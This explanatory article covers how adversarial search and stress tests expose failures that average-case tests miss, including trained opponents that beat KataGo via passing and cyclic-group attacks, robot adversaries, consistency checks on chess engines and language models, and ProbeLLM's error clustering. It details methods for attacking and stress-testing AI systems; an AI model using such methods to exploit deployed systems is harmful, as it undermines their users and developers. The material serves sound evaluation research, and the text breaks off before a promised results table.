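# Finding systematic failures in learned systems that ordinary output tests miss

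## What can a test of outputs miss?

A learned system is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training on data. Developers usually judge such a system by running it on test inputs and counting how often its output is right. A system can score almost perfectly on such a test and still have a failure mode, a recurring pattern of error with a common cause. The best-documented case is KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far above the level of any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The second program plays Go so badly that amateurs, even novices, beat it.

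KataGo had been public since 2019, and professional players practised against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness in that time.

KataGo is built around a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable constants called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The arithmetic runs in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its own weights and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. KataGo's network takes in a board position and produces, among other things, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The move probabilities already amount to a policy, which is any rule for choosing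 actions, but in normal play KataGo also searches through possible continuations before choosing a move. KataGo learned by playing games against itself (self-play), and training adjusted the network to predict the results of KataGo's search and the winner of each game.

### Coverage gaps and underspecification

Saying that tests missed a failure can mean either of two things. One is a coverage gap, where the failure would be obvious in the outputs but no test input triggers it. For example, anyone who gave the Go program KataGo the right position would see it blunder. The other is underspecification, where several different internal solutions score equally well on the test but behave differently on other inputs, so the score gives no reason to believe the system contains one rather than another.

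Suppose a network learns to add two whole numbers between 0 and 99, and a tester checks all 10,000 possible pairs. The network scores 100% whether it has learned to add digit by digit and carry or has memorised a table of 10,000 answers. With three-digit numbers, the network that carries still gets the right answers, but the memorised table has no answers for them. The difference doesn't matter if the tester only needs sums of numbers up to 99, but it does if the network will be used on invoices with larger amounts.

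D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) introduced this sense of "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, though they acknowledge older work on the same idea under names like "predictive multiplicity". They call a training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model, underspecified if it could return many models with about the same expected error on fresh data of the kind it trained on. If the pipeline selects on that error alone, arbitrary details of the training run determine which of those models it returns.

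D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the first weeks equally well. But under the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the longer illness, and under 5% at the peak of the shorter one. They plot a pair of fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

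The same thing happens in neural networks, where nobody can write down the ambiguity as neatly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance details of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% correct with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the corrupted ones. The effect varied greatly with the kind of corruption (brightening the pictures raised the standard deviation only to 0.3 points), and it also appeared in a larger model trained on far more images.

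A medical example in the same paper shows both problems. The researchers made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. They then tested the copies on a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test, and the difference was larger than expected from the smaller sample alone (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies assigned nearly identical probabilities to their diagnoses on the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones on the fifth. Leaving the fifth camera out of the test set is a coverage gap, and the different behavior of two copies with matching scores is underspecification. If a clinic installs one of these copies, the model's behavior on the fifth camera will depend on the random seed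 used in training.

Language models of the period varied in a similar way. Among 100 copies of a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the copies differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a copy's gender bias for each occupation and the actual share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

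A coverage gap can also exist without this kind of ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues recount an earlier finding that a skin-cancer classifier relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they already thought malignant. Ink predicts cancer in such photographs, so any model that does as well as possible on them will use it, and retraining with a new seed reproduces the defect. This suggests training several copies to see whether they fail alike. But KataGo's strongest network at the time of the attack had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor to train, and few people will pay to do that fifty times. These experiments also all use models from 2020 or earlier. The argument from the definition doesn't depend on a model's size, but the spreads measured in those models can't be used to estimate the spreads in current ones.

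*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) draws a related distinction between failures that a known but missing check would catch and failures that no function of the available signals can reveal. In one of its examples, a bug in a widely used training library made the calculation that updated the model wrong, but the training loss, the usual measure of progress, kept falling normally. Watching more runs in the same way would not have exposed the error, which a contributor found only by comparing the code with a published specification.

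### What an average leaves out

Write s(f, x) for the score of a system f on an input x: 1 for a right answer or a won game, 0 for a failure, and the probability of success where chance plays a part. Average-case performance is an expectation,

A(f) = E[s(f, x)], with x drawn from a test distribution P,

and worst-case performance is a minimum,

W(f) = min s(f, x), over every input x that could legally occur.

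Only A depends on P. Suppose that f is perfect except on a set of inputs B, where it always fails. Then A(f) = 1 − P(B) and W(f) = 0. As B becomes rarer under P, A(f) approaches 1 while W(f) stays at 0.

Nobody observes A directly, of course; a tester has only a finite number of trials. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

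p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n once n is above 30 or so, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred clean trials therefore leave room for a failure rate of about 3%, and 10,000 clean trials for a rate of about 0.03%.

Suppose a Go program loses only when a certain kind of position comes up, and ordinary play produces such a position in one game per million. If its developer runs 10,000 test games, the chance that none of them contains the losing position is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. With no losses, the developer concludes with 95% confidence that the program loses fewer than one game in 3,300. That conclusion is correct for ordinary play, where the true rate is about 300 times lower, but an opponent who knows how to steer the game into the losing position will beat the program almost every time.

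The statistics are correct, but the bound holds for games drawn from P, and the opponent has replaced P with another distribution, Q. If no game is more than k times as likely under Q as under P, the failure rate under Q is at most k times the failure rate under P. After 10,000 games without a failure, the developer can therefore bound the failure rate under Q by 0.0003 × k. If an opponent merely favours unusual openings, making some games up to ten times as common, the bound is 0.3%, which is still useful. Once k passes about 3,300, the bound exceeds 100% and is meaningless, and the opponent in the example has multiplied the frequency of the losing position by nearly a million.

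Playing more ordinary games is a poor way to find the failure. The developer would need about three million games to have a 95% chance of meeting the losing position even once, and would then have to recognize that a single loss among three million came from a systematic failure. The calculation also assumes that the games are independent. Test games that all begin with the same few openings resemble one another, so 10,000 of them provide less information than 10,000 independent games would.

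### Exploitability

For games there is a standard measure of how badly a policy can do against an opponent who has worked it out. Take a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Let u(σ, π) be the average payoff to an opponent who plays policy σ against a fixed policy π, and let v be the payoff the opponent's side would get if both sides played perfectly. Then

exploitability(π) = max u(σ, π) − v, with the maximum over all possible opponents σ.

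It is zero if no opponent can do better against π than against a perfect player, and it is never negative.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the definition. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, then v = 0. A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1, since an opponent can always throw paper. A player who throws rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always throws paper wins half the time, ties a quarter of the time and loses a quarter of the time. A player who picks evenly at random has an exploitability of 0. But all three players average exactly 0 against an opponent who picks evenly at random, so a tester who used only such opponents would rate them as equals.

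Nobody can compute the maximum in Go, because the game has roughly 10^172 possible states. A researcher can instead train one particular opponent and measure how well it does. Wang and colleagues point out that this gives a lower bound, since the best possible opponent does at least as well as the trained one. Suppose a version of Go has no draws and the opponent plays each colour in half the games. If both sides play perfectly, the opponent wins half a game per game played, on average. If it wins 97% of its games, the victim (the fixed system under attack) has an exploitability of at least 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

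KataGo's self-play training only approximates the idealised versions of self-play that provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, so the proof doesn't guarantee that KataGo has no exploitable weaknesses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, and in a game of this kind an equilibrium policy has zero exploitability. Millions of games of self-play should still expose easily found weaknesses and train them away. The weaknesses that remain are those that KataGo's own style of play seldom brings up, so they are also rare in games between strong programs.

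### Humanity's First Exam

An average can hide unreliability even when nobody is attacking the system. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers gave the test to 18 language models, which are neural networks that answer in text and, in this case, also accept images. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

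The best five models got 96% to 98% of the answers right on a single try. They scored 100% on a lenient measure that required only one success in four tries. Under the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family of four variants only if it answers every variant correctly on all four tries, which means 16 right answers out of 16 (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). On that measure, the five models averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

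Some drop is inevitable, because sixteen correct answers are harder to get than one, but its size indicates how the errors are distributed. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random across the questions, it would have got all sixteen right in about 70% of families, since 0.978^16 ≈ 0.70. It actually did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in particular questions or families. Failure modes would produce this pattern, but so would a few questions that are simply hard.

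Mistakes of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Models also counted poorly on *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, where their counting accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% even as their overall scores rose. Models with similar overall scores on that test could still have different strengths and weaknesses.

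None of these figures estimates how often a model fails in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the seed of a family only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so they deliberately built the exam around questions that earlier models had missed. The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. The results do show how much a single-try average can hide about repeated use. One model was right 97.8% of the time, which sounds reliable enough to run unattended, but it gave at least one wrong answer in about one of every thirteen families of easy questions.

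### How testers choose inputs, and what they observe

Humanity's First Exam differs from an ordinary test because its designers looked for questions that models get wrong. They have since invited the public to join the search, offering $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that defeat current models. Training an opponent automates this search, but it need not use information that an ordinary test lacks. The program that beat KataGo also learned from outputs. Wang and colleagues let it run KataGo's network on any position but gave it no access to the weights, so it learned from KataGo's moves and the results of the games.

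A trained opponent chooses each input based on how the particular system it is attacking responded to the last one. In an ordinary test, someone draws the inputs from P beforehand, regardless of the system being tested. In what D'Amour and colleagues call a stress test, a person designs inputs to probe a property that matters in use, such as tolerance of a new camera, and then observes the outputs.

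A theoretical result in the same paper suggests that this adjustment can matter a good deal. D'Amour and colleagues analysed pairs of simple networks with indistinguishable error on ordinary data. They could use either network's random weights to calculate a small shift of the inputs that roughly tripled that network's error and left the other's almost unchanged. A fixed list of test inputs, written without reference to the system under test, is unlikely to contain the shift that raises that system's error. The weights served only to pick the inputs, and the failure still showed up as wrong outputs.

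Examining a network's activations or weights helps with underspecification because it can distinguish two solutions that give identical outputs on the test. In the adding network, for example, a researcher might find activations that track the carried digit, and would then have some reason to expect right answers on three-digit sums before anybody had tried one. Examining activations helps less with coverage, because they exist only for inputs that somebody runs through the network. A researcher who never feeds in the losing kind of position will not see what the network does with it. The weights can be studied without any input, but in a large network they are very hard to read.

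## How can a search find the inputs on which a system fails?

A researcher can search for situations in which a game-playing system fails by training an adversarial policy, an agent optimized only to beat that system with legal moves.

### Opponents that win without playing well

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such agents in four simulated games between two robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. The other two games are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged robots. The victims were policies that an earlier team had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for only 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

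Fixing the victim's policy makes the problem much simpler. If both players learn at once, the best strategy for each keeps changing. With a fixed victim, the adversary faces a one-player problem in which the victim is part of the environment. When the game is in state s and the adversary takes action a, the victim's policy produces an action b, and the simulator computes the next state from s, a and b. The researchers could then use a standard reinforcement learning method, in which an agent tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. They rewarded the adversary for winning and penalized it for losing or tying. This requires only black-box access, because the adversary learns from the victim's actions, not its weights or activations.

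In You Shall Not Pass, a normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. This made the runner worse against a normal blocker, whose share of wins rose from 47% to 78%. But against the adversary, the blinded runner won 99% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way.

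To see whether any strange opponent would have had this effect, the researchers tried one that moved at random and one that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so strangeness alone wasn't enough there. In Kick and Defend they won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, so some of the adversary's success in that game may have come from being unfamiliar.

The victims' activations support the same conclusion. Gleave and colleagues recorded 128 activations per time step while a victim played a normal opponent, and fitted a probability model (a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions) to them. They then used the model to calculate how probable the activations from other games were. Games against the adversary produced the least probable activations, but games against the random opponent came close. A detector for unusual activations would therefore have flagged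 the random opponent almost as strongly, even though the runner beat it over 99% of the time. Unusual activations may help explain why the victim fails, but they don't predict that it will.

The attack worked less well in sumo, where a robot that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents. The attack did much worse when the robots were four-legged. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer joint positions, 15 instead of 24. That is plausible, but the four-legged robots also differ in many other ways.

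A trained opponent also tends to find one weakness and miss the others. When the researchers retrained the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

### Tree search against a frozen Go program

Unlike these robots, the Go program KataGo is especially good at its game, which also requires planning many moves ahead. Wang and colleagues also froze the victim, but they trained their adversary with a modified version of KataGo's training method, which is built around tree search.

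The part of KataGo's network that produces the move probabilities is called the policy head, and the part that estimates the chance of winning is the value head. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to build a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time:

1. Start from the current position and walk down the tree, choosing a move at each position by a fixed rule.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network on it.
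3. Average the new value estimate into every position along the path.
4. After a set number of rounds, choose a move, favouring those that the search has explored most.

Each round is one visit. The rule in step 1 balances moves that look good against moves that the search has barely tried. At a position x, it picks the move leading to the position c with the highest value of

V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

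V(c) is the average value estimate over c and everything below it in the tree, p(c) is the policy head's probability for the move, and S is the number of positions in a branch, including the top one. The constant α sets the weight given to exploration.

Suppose there are two legal moves, α is 1 and the search has already added 100 positions below x. Move A has an average value of 0.50, a policy probability of 0.6 and 80 of those positions. Move B has an average value of 0.45, a policy probability of 0.4 and the other 20. A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 ≈ 0.57, and B scores 0.45 + 0.4 × 10/21 ≈ 0.64. The search visits B next, although B has the lower average value.

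On the opponent's turn, ordinary search looks for the reply that is worst for the searching player. That makes sense in self-play, where both sides use the same network, but it's a poor way to find traps. For example, a move might lose to one correct reply that the victim's network would play only 2% of the time. Ordinary search soon concentrates on that reply and rejects the move. A search that draws replies from the victim's network will find that the move works 98% of the time.

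Wang and colleagues therefore let the victim's network choose the victim's replies inside the adversary's search tree. They tried several variants:

- **Sample.** The search draws each reply from the victim's policy head, at the cost of one run of the network. This models a victim that plays without search exactly, but it underestimates one that searches.
- **Sample with symmetry averaging.** KataGo averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board when it picks a move, and this variant does the same for the simulated replies. It can make simulating the victim up to eight times as expensive, and the adversary played no better.
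- **Recursive.** Each time the victim is to move in the adversary's tree, the program runs a complete new tree search on the victim's behalf. This multiplies the cost by the victim's number of visits. If the adversary uses 600 visits and the victim 4,096, a single move can take about 2.5 million network evaluations.

The recursive variant raised the win rate of an early adversary, which had trained only against victims without search, from 15% to 88% against a victim with eight visits. A later, stronger adversary gained nothing from it against victims with up to 128 visits, and the researchers found that testing it properly against victims with more visits took too much compute. They also proposed training a copy of the victim's network to predict the moves of a victim that searches. The copy would take little compute to run, but making it requires access to the victim's weights.

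During training, the adversary played all its games against the frozen victim and learned only from positions where it was its turn to move. Learning from the victim's moves as well would have taught it to imitate the victim. Its network started with random weights, partly because the attackers were assumed not to have KataGo's weights, and partly because a copy of KataGo might have become a slightly better Go player instead of finding a weakness.

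A random network loses nearly every game against KataGo, though, and learns little about how to win from a long series of losses. KataGo's training method helped because it also has the network predict things like who will own each point of the board at the end, which the adversary could learn even from games it lost. The adversary was also trained on a curriculum. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could begin against a weak early one and move to the next once it was winning more than half its games. In the longer of two training runs, which had 28 stages, it faced 11 successive networks playing without search, then the last of them with increasing amounts of search, from 2 visits to 131,072. For the stages with search, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

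That run took about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on. But it used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, because a victim that searches deeply needs a lot of computation in every game. A shorter run against victims without search used only 0.13% as much.

The method needs grey-box access because the attacker must be able to run the victim's network on any position. This is easy with an open-source program and harder with one that only returns moves. An adversary's initial weights can also affect which weakness it finds. Wang and colleagues modified KataGo to stop it passing (giving up its turn) too early. When they started an adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, it learned to exploit the modified version by setting up positions in which passing was the right move, but it lost to the unmodified program.

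### How close does a trained opponent get to the best one?

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method at about the same time. They fix the agent under test and train an opponent by tree search, using the agent's policy to choose the agent's replies. They call the trained opponent an approximate best response. The amount it wins is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

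The method also covers games with hidden information, such as poker. The search uses the agent's known policy to calculate the probability of each hidden hand, given the moves so far, and then samples from those hands. This works only if the possible hands are few enough to list.

Timbers and colleagues checked how tight the bound was in small games, where, unlike in Go, a computer can calculate the exact best response. In seven such games, the trained opponent faced agents that approximated perfect play and achieved between 94.9% and 99.9% of what the best response would.

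The Go tests used two versions of AlphaZero, a program whose self-play training KataGo largely follows, both with 800 visits. One version beat the other in about 77% of their games, but the trained opponent won roughly 40% of its games against that stronger version and only 20% against the weaker one. A developer who chose between them by direct play would therefore have picked the one that was easier to exploit, at least by this measure.

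When Timbers and colleagues then added a curriculum that raised the number of visits in steps from 1 to 800, the win rates rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. On either reading, the first figures had greatly understated how exploitable the programs were. If one program has a smaller lower bound on exploitability than another, the search may only have done worse against it.

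How quickly the opponent learns also indicates how hard a flaw is to find. In a small poker game, a policy of always folding and a rough approximation of perfect play had almost equal exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the search took longer to exploit the approximation. Most players would quickly notice that someone always folds, while the flaw in the other policy takes some work to find.

The method needs the agent's move probabilities. If the agent gives only moves, a tester can estimate the probabilities by querying it repeatedly or by training a model to imitate it. The result is still a valid lower bound, though usually a weaker one. The method also needs a lot of computing power, as each experiment used about 128 specialised chips just to generate games. The strength of these AlphaZero versions is uncertain because nobody had matched them against people. Wang and colleagues' estimates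 range from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly above the best.

### Using the failures of weaker versions

Training an opponent gets harder as failures get rarer, because the search receives almost no signal until it finds one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. After 300,000 training attempts, the final agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A random test of 30,000 attempts would have found no falls about three times in four, and a test of 300,000 attempts would still have had about a 6.5% chance of finding none.

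Earlier in training, the same agent had fallen much more often. For each attempt, the researchers recorded the starting pose, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent fell. They trained a second network on these records to predict the probability of a fall. To test the final agent, they drew many starting poses from the usual distribution, ran the agent only on the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. Since the predictor learned largely from weaker versions of the agent, its estimates are usually too high, but the search only needs it to rank the poses correctly.

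For the median agent, searching with the predictor found a fall after about 33 attempts. In a driving simulator, it found a failure after about 5 attempts instead of 1,000. There, the starting condition was the shape of the track and a failure was hitting a wall. The reduction in time was smaller because the predictor takes time to train. Finding a fall took 77 hours by random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it. A simpler method, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, typically needed about 10,000 attempts with the humanoid. For one humanoid it found no falls, because the agent had learned to handle those poses while still failing on others.

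Concentrating tests on risky cases exaggerates the failure rate, but the tester can correct for this by weighting each failure. If a starting condition x ordinarily occurs with probability p(x) and the tester chooses it with probability q(x), each failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. Suppose 1% of starting poses are hard, the agent falls on a tenth of those and never on the rest, and a tester uses hard poses in half of 1,000 tests. The tester sees about 50 falls and counts each as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a fall. That gives 1 fall in 1,000, which is the true rate. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 15,000 attempts, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

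The method needs no access to the final agent's weights, but it does need records from its training, so it suits developers better than outsiders. It also assumes that strong and weak versions of the agent fail in similar ways, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it is insufficient if this assumption is false. In Go, however, Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against an early KataGo network did poorly against later ones, which suggests that networks from different stages have different weaknesses. The method also draws its candidates from the ordinary distribution of starting conditions, so it will not find failures in situations that rarely arise unless an opponent creates them.

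### Comparing answers when nobody knows the right one

So far, every search has relied on a clear sign of failure, such as a lost game or a car hitting a wall. But there is no such sign when a superhuman chess program misjudges a single position. If the program says that White has a 70% chance of winning, no human can say that the figure should be 60%.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look instead for answers that cannot all be right. Let R be a relation between inputs and C a relation that the correct answers must satisfy whenever R holds. The system f is consistent if, for all inputs,

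R(x₁, x₂, …) implies C(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though this check doesn't show which.

They applied four such checks to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program whose evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Three changes should leave the evaluation the same: turning or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights, swapping the two sides' pieces, and playing the only legal move. Playing the program's recommended move should change the evaluation very little. The last two columns give the share of positions whose evaluation changed by more than the stated amount.

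| Check | Positions tested | More than 0.1 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, the estimate dropped to 0% because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

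Eight times as much search reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions in Stockfish, another superhuman chess program, but *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes later tests in which deeper search made Stockfish much more consistent. Each position in those tests had a depth beyond which the contradictions disappeared.

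Fluri and colleagues first tested random boards, then used a genetic algorithm to look for boards with the largest contradictions. A genetic algorithm repeatedly alters a set of candidates and keeps the ones that score best. It found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random testing, but fewer small ones. Only 8.9% of its boards showed a difference of more than 0.05, compared with 15.0% of random boards.

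The same approach works on questions in plain language. In 2023, GPT-4 gave clearly incompatible answers to 10.9% of pairs of questions asking whether an event would happen and whether it would not. Telling it to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9%, but contradictions between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Passing one check is therefore weak evidence that a system will pass the others. In another test, the older GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse criminal record.

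Hu and colleagues tested six language models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on pairs of chess positions that should receive the same evaluation. They rotated 500 boards without pawns by 180 degrees and counted a pair as consistent if a model's two evaluations differed by at most 300 centipawns, the value of three pawns. Even by this generous standard, no model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often wrongly labeled the rotated positions illegal.

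A simple average would have hidden most of this. Depending on the model, only 32 to 366 of the 500 pairs received two ordinary numerical scores, and an average difference over those pairs leaves out every refusal and every false claim that a position is illegal. Hu and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of consistent pairs. They made their unusual boards by playing random moves and then removing all the pawns. In 223 of the pairs, the original board also had castling rights that the turned one lacked, so the two were only approximately equivalent. But they kept only pairs that Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns of each other, a difference far too small to explain disagreements of more than 300.

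All of these chess checks need only the system's answers, but they can't detect an error that the system repeats consistently. A program that misjudges a position by the same amount whichever way the board is turned still passes the check. Somebody also has to think of a relation that the correct answers must satisfy, which is easy for a chessboard and much harder for, say, a medical diagnosis.

### Sorting errors into failure modes

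A search may return hundreds of wrong answers without showing which ones share a failure mode. If a language model gets date calculations wrong whenever the interval includes 29 February, for example, a developer who knows this can address it. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates both finding errors and grouping them by failure mode.

Their program, ProbeLLM, also uses Monte Carlo tree search, but each node in the tree is a test question instead of a board position. A second language model writes new questions, with web search and a Python interpreter to help it establish the right answers. It works in two ways. A "macro" search looks for topics unlike those already covered, and a "micro" search makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name or a number. To decide which question to build on next, the program scores each candidate v below a node u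 as

(share of v's follow-up questions that the model got wrong) + β · √(log N(u) / N(v)),

where N is the number of follow-up questions tried so far and β sets the weight on exploration. With β = 1 and 11 questions tried below u, a candidate that produced 6 errors in 10 tries scores about 1.09. One that produced no error in a single try scores about 1.55, so the program tries that one again before giving up on it.

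To group the errors, ProbeLLM has a language model describe what went wrong in each answer. It then converts each question and its description into a single list of numbers, so that similar errors get similar lists. Using the question alone would mostly group errors by subject. A clustering algorithm finds dense groups and sets outliers aside. For each group, a language model is given a few typical errors and some borderline ones, with the borderline errors paired with the most similar questions that the tested model got right. It uses these examples to describe the failure mode and its limits.

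Huang and colleagues ran the program on 12 models, starting from questions in five existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Flash got between 38% and 54% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the benchmark. Those figures are a poor guide to its error rate in ordinary use, because the program is designed to return to areas where the model has already failed. Uesato and colleagues could correct for this because they knew how likely each starting pose was in ordinary use. Nobody has a comparable distribution for questions that a language model generates during the search.

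ProbeLLM needs only the answers of the model under test, so it works on commercial systems. It is limited to questions with a verifiable answer, which excludes most advice, open-ended writing and long conversations. If the reference answer is wrong, the program can record a correct answer as an error. Its groups of errors are best treated as hypotheses, because two errors can look alike in a written description but have different causes inside the network. To check whether they share a cause, a developer would need to test new questions that fit the description or examine the network itself.

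## What did trained opponents find in superhuman Go programs?

Wang and colleagues trained opponents against frozen copies of the Go program KataGo and found two weaknesses. KataGo could end a game too early, while it was losing on points, and it could fail to detect that an opponent was about to capture a very large group of its stones.

### The rules behind the two attacks

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. Stones stay where they are placed unless the opponent fills their group's last liberty, which captures the group and removes it from the board.

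A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. In the scoring normally used for computer Go, players get one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection in areas that border only their stones. White also gets a fixed bonus, 6.5 points in these tests, for moving second.

When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are "dead", meaning that they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. Suppose Black has surrounded a hundred empty points and one dead white stone. Human players would remove the stone and give Black the whole area. Under automatic scoring, the area borders both colours and counts for neither player. The version of automatic scoring that Wang and colleagues used does remove dead stones, but only where an algorithm can prove that the surrounding territory is safe.

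### The passing attack

The first adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. In a game between people, most of the scattered stones would have been dead. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. The adversary scored its corner, while KataGo got no points for the large empty areas that contained scattered stones.

This adversary, using 600 visits per move, won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search is about as strong as a weak professional. The adversary had trained on about 92,000 games, which took the equivalent of 20.4 days on a single graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

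In another sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it didn't pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by about 135 points, when it was actually one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of these games, close to the actual 98.8%, so a neural network can learn to judge such positions.

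KataGo's losses were real, though they show poor handling of a scoring rule more than a lack of skill at Go. Some people suspected that KataGo was following human custom, under which it would have won, but Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for playing in a human style. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as input, and it had trained under many sets of rules, none more common than the one used in the tests.

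A little search was enough to stop the attack. Even when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly, it won only 8% of games against KataGo with 16 visits and couldn't exploit KataGo at all with 32 or more. Without search, KataGo was also vulnerable to much cruder attacks. A script that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games against it as White.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo with a hand-written rule that forbids passing until the only legal moves left are inside territory that is certainly safe. The patched program was almost as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

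### The cyclic attack

The researchers next trained a new adversary against the patched program. It learned to capture a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a closed loop. The adversary places stones inside and outside the loop, and KataGo doesn't defend the loop until it is too late to save it.

The table gives the results of both attacks. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. "Original" means KataGo without the rule against early passing.

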